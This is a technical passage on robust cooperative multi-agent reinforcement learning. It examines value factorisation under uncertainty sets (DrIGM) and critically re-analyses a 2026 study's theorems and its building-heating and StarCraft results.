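Single-agent robust training often loses some return in the training environment, but these comparisons don't show that it must. On the drone, the losses ranged from 1% to 21% and depended more on the method than on how much protection it gave. RAPO on the walking robots and MPO in 2019 earned roughly the same returns as their ordinary counterparts. A method with a moderate, physically plausible uncertainty set and a reliable way to solve for the worst case seems to lose little on tasks like these.

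However, a "roughly level" result doesn't rule out a real loss. With five seeds per method and seed-to-seed variation of 10%, as in the earlier example, a robust agent could lose 5% or even 10% and still appear to tie. The robust methods' designers also ran all of these comparisons, and a weak baseline makes the measured loss look smaller. The published losses are therefore more likely to be somewhat too small than too large.

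Simulated locomotion may also favour robust training, because a steady gait can suit both the nominal robot and a slightly heavier one. A robot choosing between a wet floor and a longer detour, however, has to give up either safety or speed. Single agents can therefore earn equal returns with robust and non-robust training in the training environment, so the same result in cooperative teams would not by itself show that teams are different.

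## How robustness is defined for a team whose members see only part of the state

In a cooperative team, all agents share one reward, but each must act on its own limited view of the state. A robust method for such a team must define a worst case for the whole team in a way that still lets each agent choose its own action.

### Acting on a private history

Researchers usually model these teams as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Like an MDP, it has states, transition probabilities and rewards, but the transitions and the reward depend on the joint action, the combination of all the agents' actions. No agent sees the state directly. At each step, agent i receives an observation and chooses its next action based on its action-observation history h_i, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far. According to *SACHI* (2026), the central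 difficulty is that the reward depends on what every agent does, but each agent acts without access to its teammates' observations, histories or intended actions.

Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, warn that even well-trained multi-agent systems can fail when the real environment differs from the training one. Partial views make this worse. Suppose one robot carries a parcel to a lift in ten moves and a second robot, which can't see the first, opens the lift door. In the training environment every move succeeds, so the second robot learns to open the door at exactly step 10, and the team earns 10. If each move now fails 5% of the time and has to be repeated, the parcel arrives on time in only 60% of attempts and the expected reward drops to 6, whereas a second robot that could see the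 parcel would wait for it.

The second robot can protect the team by holding the door open for one extra step, which lowers the reward by 0.5. The parcel then gets into the lift 90% of the time despite the failures, for an expected reward of about 8.5. In the training environment, the team gets 9.5 instead of 10. It loses that 0.5 only because the second robot can't see the first. A robust team with partial views can therefore get a lower return in the training environment than a fully informed one.

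### One value for the team, one for each agent

Most value-based methods for these teams use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and often the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts using only its own history.

Learning a separate value for every joint action quickly becomes impractical. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Value factorisation instead learns a function Q_i(h_i, a_i) for each agent, which takes 50 values in this example, and combines these into a team value Q_tot(h, a), where h is the joint history and a the joint action. For the agents to act separately, their individual best actions must together form a best joint action. This requirement is called individual-global-max, or IGM:

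( best a_1 under Q_1(h_1, ·), …, best a_N under Q_N(h_N, ·) ) is a joint action that maximises Q_tot(h, ·)

The three standard forms satisfy it in different ways. VDN adds up the agents' values. QMIX passes them through a mixing network with non-negative weights, so the team value never falls when one agent's value rises. QTRAN learns a separate team value and adds a correction, which depends on the joint history, to the sum of the agents' values. The corrected sum must equal the team value at the agents' preferred joint action and be at least as high as the team value at every other joint action.

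*ReMIX* (Mei, Zhou and Lan, 2023) describes factorisation as a projection, in which the algorithm calculates targets for the team value and then fits the closest function that its form can represent. QMIX's fit can be poor when the ranking of one agent's actions depends on what another agent does, as when two robots carrying a table have to pick the same door. *ReMIX* weights the fit to reduce an upper bound on the return lost to a poor fit.

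### The timing of the worst case

When agents see only part of the state, the robust return also depends on when an imagined adversary chooses the worst model. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) study this for a single agent in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*. The adversary either commits to a model before the first step or chooses again at every step. In their example of a delivery drone, a dented blade illustrates the first case because it causes an unknown drift that stays the same for the whole flight, and the wind illustrates the second because it keeps changing.

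If the agent sees the full state and the uncertainty set is rectangular, the robust return is the same whether the adversary commits to a choice at the start or can change it later. The agent then needs no memory, so the adversary gains nothing from changing its choice. An agent with a partial view generally needs memory, and the adversary can exploit what has happened so far. In one of the paper's examples, which uses a rectangular set, the best guaranteed return is 66⅔ if the adversary commits and 65½ if it doesn't.

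The guaranteed return also depends on whether the adversary moves before or after the agent's current action. In another example, it is 150 if the adversary moves first and 30 if it moves second. A simple bet gives the same two values. One action wins 300 with probability p, the other wins 300 with probability 1−p, and the adversary can set p anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If the adversary sees the action first, it can make that action win only 10% of the time, for an average return of 30. If the adversary moves first, the agent can pick either action with equal probability and win half the time, for an average of 150.

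These choices affect how much robustness lowers returns in the training environment. An adversary that can choose again at every step has every option that a committed one has, so no policy's robust return is higher against it. In the exact theory, the return lost in the training environment is at most the gap between the ordinary policy's nominal and worst-case returns, and this gap is at least as wide when the adversary can keep choosing. Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier methods for single agents with partial views. Four let the adversary choose again at every step after seeing the agent's action, and two make it commit at the start. One of the four was designed for a problem with a single fixed model but solves the version in which the adversary can change the model at every step.

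### The requirement called DrIGM

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists the choice of uncertainty set among the open challenges for robust multi-agent learning. Qu and colleagues use one set for the whole team. It is rectangular across joint histories and joint actions, so the adversary can choose new transition probabilities at every step, after seeing everything the team has seen and done. The robust team value is the team's value under the least favourable model:

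Q_rob(h, a) = min over P in the set of Q_tot(h, a) under P

Distributionally robust IGM (DrIGM) applies the IGM requirement to this robust team value instead of the ordinary one. Each agent has its own robust value function, and the agents' separate best actions must together maximise Q_rob. With a radius of zero, DrIGM is the same as IGM.

The model that is worst for one agent may not be the worst for the team. Qu and colleagues show with an example that, for this reason, computing robust values by taking the minimum over models separately for each agent, as in single-agent robust training, can fail.

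### Two agents and two models

In the example, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and both see the full state. The uncertainty set contains just two models, P1 and P2, which differ in what follows the joint actions (1,2) and (2,1). Leaving out a common factor, the team values are:

| Joint action | Value under P1 | Value under P2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1,2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
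| (2,1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2,2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A list of candidate models like this one suits problems that experts disagree about how to model. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives such disagreement as its reason for studying these sets.

Under either model, the team value is a sum of agent values, as VDN requires:

| Agent and action | Value under P1 | Value under P2 | Minimum |
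|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, action 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If agent 1 chooses action 2, the team value rises by 0.3 if P1 is correct and falls by 0.1 if P2 is correct. Agent 2 choosing action 1 has the same effect. The robust team makes exactly one of these choices, by playing (1,1) or (2,2), and gets 0.7 under both models.

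The paper doesn't calculate how much robustness lowers the training return here, but it follows from the values. If P1 is the training environment, the best non-robust team plays (2,1) and earns 1.0, while the robust team earns 0.7, giving up 0.3 to raise its worst case from 0.6 to 0.7. If P2 is the training environment, the robust team gives up only 0.1 and its worst case improves by 0.3. Robustness can therefore still lower the training return when there are several agents and the team solves the problem exactly.

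Agents that take their minimums separately both place a bet. They play (2,1), which has a worst case of 0.6 and is not the robust optimum. If the training environment is P1, they still earn the full 1.0 there. A team that has failed to become robust can therefore appear to have become robust without losing return in the training environment.

Whether the separate minimums fail depends on how the team value is divided between the agents, although the paper doesn't mention this. VDN determines only the sum of the agents' values, and nothing in the ordinary problem fixes how to divide it, so separate minimums are unreliable. For example, under P2, one can add 0.5 to both of agent 1's values and subtract 0.5 from both of agent 2's without changing any team value. Agent 1's minimums are then 0 and 0.3, and agent 2's are 0 and 0.1, so the agents play (2,2), which is a robust optimum.

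### A gap in the first theorem

Theorem 1 in Qu and colleagues replaces the agents' separate worst cases with one they all share. Let ā be a joint action with the highest robust value, and let P_worst be a model that minimises the team's value for ā. Every agent takes its values from P_worst. According to the theorem, these values satisfy DrIGM if each model in the set has agent values that satisfy IGM.

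The next few paragraphs check the proof independently. IGM guarantees that the agents' separate choices maximise the team value under P_worst. The last step of the proof assumes that these choices also maximise the robust team value. That follows if P_worst is the worst model for every joint action, because its team values then equal the robust ones. But the definition of P_worst only requires it to be the worst model for the joint action ā.

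In the two-model example, both robust optima, (1,1) and (2,2), are worth 0.7 under either model, so both P1 and P2 qualify as P_worst. With values from P1, both agents bet and play (2,1). With values from P2, neither bets, and they play (1,2). Neither (2,1) nor (1,2) is robust-optimal. In a remark, Qu and colleagues find values that lead to (1,1) or (2,2), but only by taking one agent's values from P1 and the other's from P2, which their definition rules out because it requires both agents to use the same model.

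The theorem requires a rectangular set, so it does not strictly cover the two-model set. A rectangular set would also contain the models that combine P1's outcome for one joint action with P2's outcome for the other. One of these combinations is worst everywhere, with values of 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. This holds for any rectangular set because the adversary chooses each transition separately. Kim and Sreenath state that, for any fixed policy that depends only on the current state, a single model gives the worst case in every state.

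Rectangularity ensures that such a model exists, but the theorem's definition doesn't require P_worst to be that model. P1 is also in the enlarged set and still minimises the value of ā, so the definition still allows values that lead to (2,1). Requiring P_worst to be worst for every pair of joint history and joint action fixes this. The training algorithms already take the minimum separately for each such pair.

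### Robust values that no longer factorise

Theorem 2 states that agent values of the VDN, QMIX or QTRAN form satisfy DrIGM if every model in the uncertainty set has values of that form. The proof shows that each form implies IGM and then applies Theorem 1.

That premise is hard to satisfy, especially for VDN. With two agents and two actions each, the team value is a sum of the agents' individual values only if the values of (1,1) and (2,2) add up to the same total as those of (1,2) and (2,1). A rectangular set around the nominal model normally includes models that change the outcome of just one joint action, which breaks this equality. Qu and colleagues point out that only the worst-case model needs to satisfy IGM, but even this weaker condition doesn't ensure that VDN or QMIX can represent that model's values.

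The enlarged two-model set is a case where they can't. Both P1 and P2 have exact VDN values, but in the worst-case model the totals are 1.4 and 1.0. QMIX also fails, because agent 1 should choose action 1 if agent 2 does and action 2 otherwise. QTRAN's condition holds only if both agents are indifferent between their actions, so they could still choose (1,2) or (2,1).

A VDN team would have to approximate these values. Suppose the training data contain each joint action equally often. Agent 1's action 2 then has a higher average robust value than its action 1, at 0.65 against 0.55, and agent 2's action 1 leads its action 2 by the same margin. The team plays (2,1), just like the agents with separate minimums. It earns 1.0 under P1 but has no protection against P2, even though its targets were the correct robust values. An experiment that measured only the return in the training environment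 would show no loss of return, so interpreting such a result also requires measuring the team's return under shifted dynamics.

Robust values can also be easier to factorise than ordinary ones. In Qu and colleagues' second example, P1 is both the training and the test environment, with team values of 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5 for the joint actions in the same order as before. Under P2, every joint action is worth 0.4. VDN can represent the values under P2 exactly but not those under P1, since 0.7 + 0.5 does not equal 0.4 + 1.0. Qu and colleagues present this as a case where IGM fails and DrIGM helps.

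A check of the numbers doesn't support that conclusion. IGM itself doesn't fail under P1. Agent 1 does better with action 2 and agent 2 does better with action 1, whatever the other agent does, so QMIX can represent the values exactly. VDN also finds the best joint action. If the four joint actions are equally common, its closest fit to P1 is:

| Joint action | True value under P1 | VDN fit | Robust value |
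|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| (1,2) | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| (2,1) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| (2,2) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The ordinary VDN team plays (2,1) and earns 1.0. This holds even if the four joint actions aren't equally common, because in any least-squares fit to data that include all four, the absolute errors sum to 0.2, and (2,1) leads each joint action that differs from it in one agent's choice by at least 0.3.

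The robust team, by contrast, has no reason to prefer any joint action, because all four have a robust value of 0.4. It could lose anywhere from 0 to 0.6 in return in the training environment, depending on how the agents break the tie. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes breaking such ties by choosing a robust-optimal policy that no other policy dominates. That rule would select (2,1) and reduce the loss to zero, but DrIGM doesn't include a tie-breaking rule. The example therefore shows that robustness can make factorisation easier without increasing the return.

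Easier factorisation can raise the return in the training environment, but it takes different numbers. In the following constructed case, the safe-looking action 2 for agent 1 is vulnerable to a shift:

| Joint action | Training environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (1,2) | 0 | 0 |
| (2,1) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| (2,2) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With equal amounts of data on each joint action, an ordinary VDN team compares an average of 0.5 for agent 1's action 1 with 0.7 for its action 2. Agent 1 therefore chooses action 2, and the team earns 0.7. The robust VDN team compares 0.5 with 0.4, so agent 1 chooses action 1. Agent 2 does the same, and the team earns 1.0 in the training environment, 0.3 more than the ordinary team.

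This doesn't contradict the exact theory. The ordinary team missed its optimum because VDN couldn't represent its values. The fair control is an ordinary team with a less restrictive factorisation. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a later method, QPLEX, can in theory represent everything that satisfies IGM, although its usual implementations can't. If an ordinary team with a flexible enough factorisation also earns 1.0, robustness only compensated for a weak factorisation.

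### The training targets

The robust methods keep the structure of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN but change the target that the team value is trained to match. Each agent has a recurrent network that summarises its history and outputs its action values. To calculate a target, the algorithm combines the agents' preferred actions at the next step into a joint action ā′ and computes the team value Q_tot(h′, ā′), so it doesn't have to search over all joint actions.

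For a contamination set, the target is the ordinary one with the smaller discount factor, γ(1−ρ), described earlier. For a total-variation set, it is

r + γ · { (1−ρ) · η − max(0, η − Q_tot(h′, ā′)) }

Here an additional network computes η from the state and joint action. η corresponds to α in the single-agent dual, and the average of the expression in braces equals that dual when the lowest value is zero. If each joint action has only one possible outcome in training, the total-variation and contamination sets are identical, and the two targets agree once η is correct.

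Both targets rely on the assumption that the worst state is worth zero, which is false in the paper's building-control task unless the code first shifts the rewards upwards. When all values are negative, the total-variation target can lose its pessimism, because the paper restricts η to zero or above and the best choice in that range is η = 0, which leaves the ordinary target. If the code allows a negative η, the target moves a share ρ of the probability from the best outcomes to an imaginary state worth zero. As with contamination sets, that shouldn't change the ranking of actions when every episode has the same length. The paper doesn't discuss this case.

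### What the agents know together and separately

Qu and colleagues assume that all the agents' observations, taken together, reveal the full state. This excludes problems where part of the state is hidden from every agent, such as the wear on a motor without a sensor. Under this assumption, a central controller with access to every observation would face an ordinary robust MDP, where it makes no difference whether the adversary commits in advance. The assumption doesn't guarantee the same for agents that each act on their own history.

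Those agents can also earn less than the team value. Suppose agent 2 sees a light that is red or green with equal probability. Agent 1 can't see it, and the team earns 1 if agent 1 names the right colour. The agents' observations together reveal the state, so the assumption holds, and the Bellman equation gives a team value of 1. But without communication, agent 1 can only guess, so the team earns 0.5 on average.

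Theorem 1 doesn't rule out this situation, because it applies to one joint history at a time. When the light is red, agent 1's values should favour red, and when it is green they should favour green. Agent 1's own history is the same in both cases, so no single function Q_1(h_1, a_1) can do both. Marchesini and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that use the true state in training, because the best joint action given the state is the best for a team that sees everything. They prove that, because of QMIX's architecture, using the state adds no bias to the agents' choices. In their experiments, constant or random inputs to the mixing network could work as well as the true state or better.

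The example with the light also shows that Theorem 3 doesn't give a lower bound on the return of agents acting separately. By the theorem, if the test environment is in the uncertainty set, the robust team value is never higher than the team value in the test environment. This follows from the definition of a minimum and doesn't depend on DrIGM. But both values assume that the team pools its observations. In the example, at a radius of zero, both are 1, while the agents acting separately get a return of 0.5.

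For such teams, the loss from robustness in the training environment has to be the difference in return between the best robust and the best non-robust policies that agents can follow using only their own histories. Comparing a robust team's return with the pooled value would attribute the loss from guessing in the example above to robustness, although the best non-robust team also gets only 0.5.

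## The 2026 study that found no necessary cost in cooperative teams

Qu and colleagues tested their robust teams under shifted conditions and in the environment where the teams had trained. They report that robust training doesn't necessarily lower a cooperative team's return in the training environment, and that in several cases it raised the return. They say robust training often does lower a single agent's return there. However, their tables only give returns under shifted conditions, and the evidence for the claim about teams is a few points in one figure.

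### One agent for each zone of a building

The main task comes from *SustainGym* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2023), a collection of five simulated energy problems. A building has several zones, and each agent sets the heating for one zone every five minutes. An episode lasts one day, or 288 steps. The whole team receives the reward

r = −(1−β) · ‖a‖ − β · ‖T_target − T‖

Here, a is the list of all the agents' heating actions, T is the list of zone temperatures, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The weight β balances comfort against energy use. The reward is never positive, so a day's return is the negative of that day's total penalty. Qu and colleagues convert the return to a score, (return + 9,000)/9,000. A score of 1 means no penalty, and a score of 0 means a penalty of 9,000 points.

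They trained VDN, QMIX and QTRAN teams in three versions: ordinary, robust with a contamination set, and robust with a total-variation set. Every team trained for 600 episodes in Tucson, which has a hot, dry climate, and each version had five seeds. The finished teams then ran 50 one-day episodes in each test:

| Test | Location | Days |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Tucson | 1–200 |
| Climate | Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso, Seattle, New York | 1–200 |
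| Season | Tucson | 400–600 |
| Climate and season | New York | 400–600 |

The test without a shift uses the same days as the training, so it measures the return in the training environment.

Qu and colleagues chose the radius by testing on Tampa and Honolulu, so those two cities are not independent tests of the robust teams. They don't report which radius they chose for the building or how many they tried. They also don't describe a comparable search for the ordinary teams, whose discount factor stayed at about 0.997.

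### Returns under the three shifts

Qu and colleagues report that the robust teams consistently did better than the ordinary ones in the climate test. Scores fell as the climate became less like Tucson's, and New York's climate differs the most.

The study gives exact scores for the other two tests. In the tables below, the figure after ± is the standard error over five seeds, and the percentage is the change from the ordinary team's score. GroupDR is an earlier robust method for teams.

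Tucson in another season:

| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 ± 0.012 | 0.895 ± 0.008 | 0.816 ± 0.036 |
| Total variation | 0.898 ± 0.008 (+2%) | 0.916 ± 0.006 (+2%) | 0.861 ± 0.006 (+6%) |
| Contamination | 0.869 ± 0.013 (−1%) | 0.911 ± 0.005 (+2%) | 0.825 ± 0.028 (+1%) |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.040 (−29%) | 0.499 ± 0.022 (−44%) | 0.508 ± 0.048 (−38%) |

New York in another season:

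| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| Total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 (+43%) | 0.520 ± 0.048 (+9%) | 0.733 ± 0.026 (+12%) |
| Contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 (+25%) | 0.500 ± 0.075 (+5%) | 0.682 ± 0.026 (+4%) |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 (+42%) | 0.383 ± 0.053 (−20%) | 0.520 ± 0.049 (−20%) |

Qu and colleagues' own robust teams did better than the ordinary ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. With five seeds per version, a difference has to be about 2.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. Only the difference for the total-variation VDN team in New York reaches that, at 3.0 standard errors. The 11 wins are also not independent, because each ordinary team appears in two comparisons per table and the same trained teams appear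 in both tables.

The percentages depend on setting the zero point at 9,000. In New York, the total-variation VDN team's 43% gain corresponds to a one-third drop in the penalty, from 5,040 to 3,357. In Tucson, the gain is only 2%, but the penalty fell 17%, from 1,107 to 918. When scores are close to 1, a small difference in score can be a sizeable share of the energy use and discomfort the team is meant to reduce.

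The seasonal shift may be milder than it sounds. If the day numbers count from 1 January, the teams trained on days from January to mid-July and were tested on days from early February to late August of the following year. About five sixths of the test dates would then fall in the part of the year that the teams had trained on, which would explain why the ordinary teams still scored between 0.82 and 0.90.

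It is also unclear how well an uncertainty set over transitions describes a change of climate. Yeh and colleagues list outdoor temperature as what shifts in this task, but it is part of the state. If the building stays the same, a zone at 20 degrees loses heat in New York as it would in Tucson on an equally cold day. The main difference is that New York has many more cold days. A team trained in Tucson does well in New York if its networks output sensible actions in states that were rare or absent in training. Planning for unlikely transitions from Tucson's states doesn't teach the team this directly, though it could help by making the learned values simpler.

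### Why GroupDR is not a like-for-like comparison

GroupDR's low scores in Tucson may reflect its training data rather than a large loss from robust training, so they are weak evidence that the other robust teams are exceptional. The other teams trained only in Tucson. GroupDR first estimates the worst-case reward from data collected in the five cities other than New York, then trains the team on episodes drawn at random from those five cities. If GroupDR also had 600 episodes, only about 120 of them took place in Tucson.

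A team that does a fifth of its training in Tucson should do worse there than one that does all of its training there, whether or not either is robust. Separating the effect of robust training from the effect of training less in Tucson would require a non-robust team trained on the same mix of five cities, which Qu and colleagues don't report.

In the climate test, the difference in data favours GroupDR because it trained in Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso and Seattle. The researchers note that its scores hardly changed with the severity of the shift, and they attribute this to its reliance on worst-case rewards from its training environments. A simpler explanation may be that New York was the only test climate GroupDR had not trained in.

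New York is the fairest test because no method trained there. With VDN, GroupDR and the total-variation team scored about the same, at 0.624 and 0.627. With QMIX and QTRAN, GroupDR did worse than even the ordinary teams. GroupDR originally used only VDN, and Qu and colleagues extended it to the other two. They also used a VDN-trained policy to collect the data for GroupDR's reward estimates, so the data may suit the VDN version best.

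### StarCraft with noisy positions

The second task is a battle from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit. On the map 3s_vs_5z, three ranged units fight five stronger melee units. Qu and colleagues trained ordinary VDN and QMIX teams and versions with contamination sets, again using five seeds. They left out QTRAN because earlier work had found that it does poorly on SMAC.

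At test time, Qu and colleagues added random noise to each agent's observations of enemy positions. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the agents knew little about where their enemies were. With small radii, the robust teams won significantly more battles than the ordinary ones. As the radius grew, the improvement increased and then shrank. They attribute the decline to excessive conservatism.

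The noise changes what the agents see but not how the units move and fight. Qu and colleagues define their uncertainty sets over the agents' joint histories, so in principle a change in observations counts as a change in the model. But the noisy environment lies outside every contamination set with a radius ρ below 1. In every model in such a set, the next observation follows the nominal model with probability at least 1−ρ. Agents see exact positions under the nominal model, but almost never do when the noise is continuous. The guarantee in Qu and colleagues' third theorem covers only test environments inside the set, so it doesn't explain these wins.

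Robustness to one kind of disturbance also does little to predict robustness to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 82,000 experiments, found that teams able to cope with noise in every agent's actions may fail when one agent's observations are noisy.

The StarCraft results are the only ones in the study that vary the radius ρ, so they could have shown how the loss in the training environment changes with it. However, the published comparison gives win rates with noise added, so the claim about training environments depends on the building results alone.

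### The claim and its evidence

Qu and colleagues make the claim in a short paragraph after the building results. They write that robust training of a single agent often lowers the return in the training environment by making policies more conservative. In a team, they argue, it also reduces errors caused by partial observability and decentralised execution, which can make up for the conservatism. They repeat the finding in their conclusion but not in their abstract, which mentions only gains under shifted conditions. Yeh's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations*, includes the study as a chapter, and its abstract also emphasises out-of-distribution performance.

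The supporting data are the Tucson points in the plot of the climate test. The plot has standard errors, but Qu and colleagues don't give a table of the Tucson scores or say which teams improved or by how much. Three factorisation methods and two kinds of uncertainty set allow at most six comparisons.

If the Tucson scores vary between seeds about as much as the seasonal scores do, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two VDN teams is 0.033, or about 300 penalty points a day. Total-variation training could then lower the true score by 0.03 and still appear to tie with ordinary training, or even beat it. A loss of 300 points would be more than a quarter of what the ordinary VDN team lost in the seasonal test. The margin is 0.023 (about 200 points) for QMIX and 0.084 (about 760 points) for QTRAN.

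The seasonal table comes closest to giving exact figures for the training environment. In it, the total-variation teams were ahead by 0.021 to 0.045, and the contamination teams ranged from 0.008 behind to 0.016 ahead. These results are consistent with the claim that robust training need not lower the return, and they show no sign of a large loss. The results don't confirm a gain, because none of the differences is significant and the test still includes some shift.

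The study's claim is correct if it means only that robustness doesn't *necessarily* lower the return. This also holds for single agents, such as the delivery robot under two of its three uncertainty sets. A difference between teams and single agents would be new, but the study has no single-agent results to compare with its team results.

If some robust teams really earned higher returns in Tucson, the ordinary teams had not reached their optimum, perhaps because they had too little training, an unsuitable discount factor, inaccurate values or a factorisation that doesn't fit the task. Readers can check some of these explanations against the published settings.

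### A smaller discount factor under another name

Qu and colleagues' contamination teams differ from ordinary teams only in using the discount factor γ(1−ρ). An ordinary team with that discount factor and the same random seed would learn the same policy. Any difference between a contamination team and an ordinary one is therefore due to the discount factor.

The effect on the planning horizon can be large. For the building, Qu and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/288, which gives a horizon of one day:

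| Radius | Discount factor used | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9965 | 24 hours |
| 0.001 | 0.9955 | 19 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.9866 | 6 hours |
| 0.05 | 0.9467 | 1.6 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.8969 | 48 minutes |

A shorter horizon can raise the return when data are limited, as in the earlier single-agent example, and this could easily happen with heating. Most of the benefit of correcting a zone's temperature comes soon afterwards, so a team that plans only six hours ahead loses little. Planning a full day ahead would matter more if the heating were too weak to catch up after a sudden cold spell.

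The agents also have little information about the distant future. Their state includes the current outdoor temperature and sunshine but no clock or forecast. During training, each network processes the eight steps before the one it learns from, so it has about 40 minutes of history to tell whether the sun is rising or setting. Predictions of penalties 20 hours ahead will be poor for most days, and including them in the value mostly adds noise.

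The StarCraft results can be read the same way. The robust teams there used contamination sets, so varying ρ meant varying the discount factor. The win rate could have risen and then fallen because the original discount factor was somewhat too high for the task and the largest radii made it much too low. In that case, the best radius reflects the original discount factor more than the amount of noise.

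*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* varied 15 settings and concluded that tuning them is critical for trustworthy teams. In the building task, choosing the contamination teams' radius on Tampa and Honolulu amounted to tuning their discount factor on two shifted environments. A fair baseline would be an ordinary team whose discount factor was tuned with the same search. That team would match the contamination team exactly, so the comparison would show no separate benefit from robustness.

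### How far ahead the teams could learn to plan

Another reported setting suggests that none of the building teams learned to plan a day ahead. Value-based algorithms like these calculate their training targets from a frozen copy of the network, called the target network. Qu and colleagues report replacing this copy every 25,000 steps. Training lasts 600 episodes of 288 steps, or 172,800 steps in total, so the copy is replaced only six times.

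Each target is one observed reward plus the discounted value from the frozen copy. The first copy is an untrained network with outputs near zero, so at first the team learns to predict only the next reward. After one replacement it can predict two rewards, and after six it can predict seven, which cover 35 minutes. If the interval counts network updates instead, which happen every second step, there are three replacements and the limit is four steps, or 20 minutes. These limits are calculated from the published settings, and network errors could make them somewhat inexact, but the team cannot learn from these targets about rewards much further ahead.

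With so short a limit, a small radius can hardly affect the team:

| Radius | Weight on the next reward | Weight on the seventh reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 |

At ρ = 0.01, the contamination team and the ordinary team would learn almost the same values, and most of the difference between their scores would be chance. A noticeable effect would need a radius closer to 0.1. The small and mostly insignificant differences for the contamination teams are compatible with either radius, so one can't tell which case applies without knowing the radius Qu and colleagues used.

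The limit also weakens the ordinary teams as a baseline. The score adds up penalties over a whole day, while the teams could learn to consider only about half an hour. They may still have done well, since heating rewards quick corrections, but there is no evidence that they came close to the best possible return in Tucson. The robust teams had the same limit, so neither had finished learning after 600 episodes, and the difference between their scores is a poor estimate of the exact cost C(ρ). Replacing the target network more often and training until the ordinary team's Tucson score stopped rising would give a much better estimate.

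### Total variation with negative rewards

The total-variation teams had the larger gains, and their targets don't reduce so directly to a smaller discount factor. The part of the target that follows the immediate reward can be rewritten as

γ · { min(Q, η) − ρ · η }

where Q is the team value at the next step and η comes from the additional network. As noted earlier, this target can lose its pessimism in the building task, where rewards are never positive, unless the code adds a constant to them before training. Qu and colleagues describe no such constant for training, although they do add one when they convert returns to scores. Their published code would settle the matter.

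If the rewards were not shifted and η can't be negative, as in Qu and colleagues' equation, the "robust" teams trained exactly like ordinary ones and any difference in score is chance. But the total-variation teams were ahead in all six tabulated comparisons, once by three standard errors, which counts against chance. And the network for η, as described in the paper, ends in a plain linear layer, which can output negative numbers unless the code clips them.

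If η can be negative, the imagined disturbance leads to a state worth zero, which is better than anything that can actually happen. Suppose a team loses 4 points at every step. Its ordinary value is −4 × 288 = −1,152. With deterministic transitions and ρ = 0.01, training would give −4 × 74.4 = −298 for both total-variation and contamination sets. The true worst-case value can't be higher than −1,152, so the learned value is no longer the lower bound that a robust value should be.

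The choice of actions can still be right, but the targets would then differ little from those of the contamination teams. The two targets agree when each joint action has a single outcome, which is almost true here because building temperatures change slowly and predictably over five minutes. With the same radius, the two kinds of team should score nearly the same.

The total-variation teams scored higher in all six cells of the two tables, by between 0.005 and 0.076. Qu and colleagues may have chosen different radii for them, or chance may explain much of the difference. The extra network could also have helped for a reason unrelated to a worst case. The term min(Q, η) caps the next value at η, which limits overestimates but not underestimates. Suppose the correct next value is −300, η is −300 and ρ is 0.1. If the team's network overestimates the next value as −280, the expression in braces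 is −300 + 30 = −270, the same as without the error. If the network underestimates it as −320, the expression falls to −290.

The protection is only partial, because the network for η learns from the same team values, and if they are all too high, η will be too. Still, ordinary VDN, QMIX and QTRAN have no such cap. Training an ordinary team with a second value network, and using the lower of the two estimates, would show whether the cap accounts for the gain.

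### Did partial views have anything to do with it?

Qu and colleagues' explanation depends on the agents' limited views, but in the building those views are fairly complete. Each agent observes the temperature of its own zone, the outdoor and ground temperatures, and the heat from sunshine and from the people inside. It lacks only the temperatures of the other zones and its teammates' current actions. All the agents receive the same information about the weather, and the weather is what changes most between the test environments.

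The missing temperatures matter somewhat because of how the reward combines the zones. Suppose an agent's zone is 1 degree off target. If all the other zones are on target, correcting the agent's zone lowers the temperature term from 1 to 0. If one other zone is 3 degrees off, the term is √(9 + 1), or 3.16, and the same correction lowers it by only 0.16. The agent's best trade-off between comfort and energy therefore depends on temperatures it can't see.

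Contamination training can't correct that kind of error, because it shrinks only the value of what follows, and the difficulty in this example lies in the immediate reward. It can't correct errors in factorisation either. A square root of a sum of squares is not a sum of separate terms for each agent, so VDN can't represent even the immediate reward exactly, with or without robustness.

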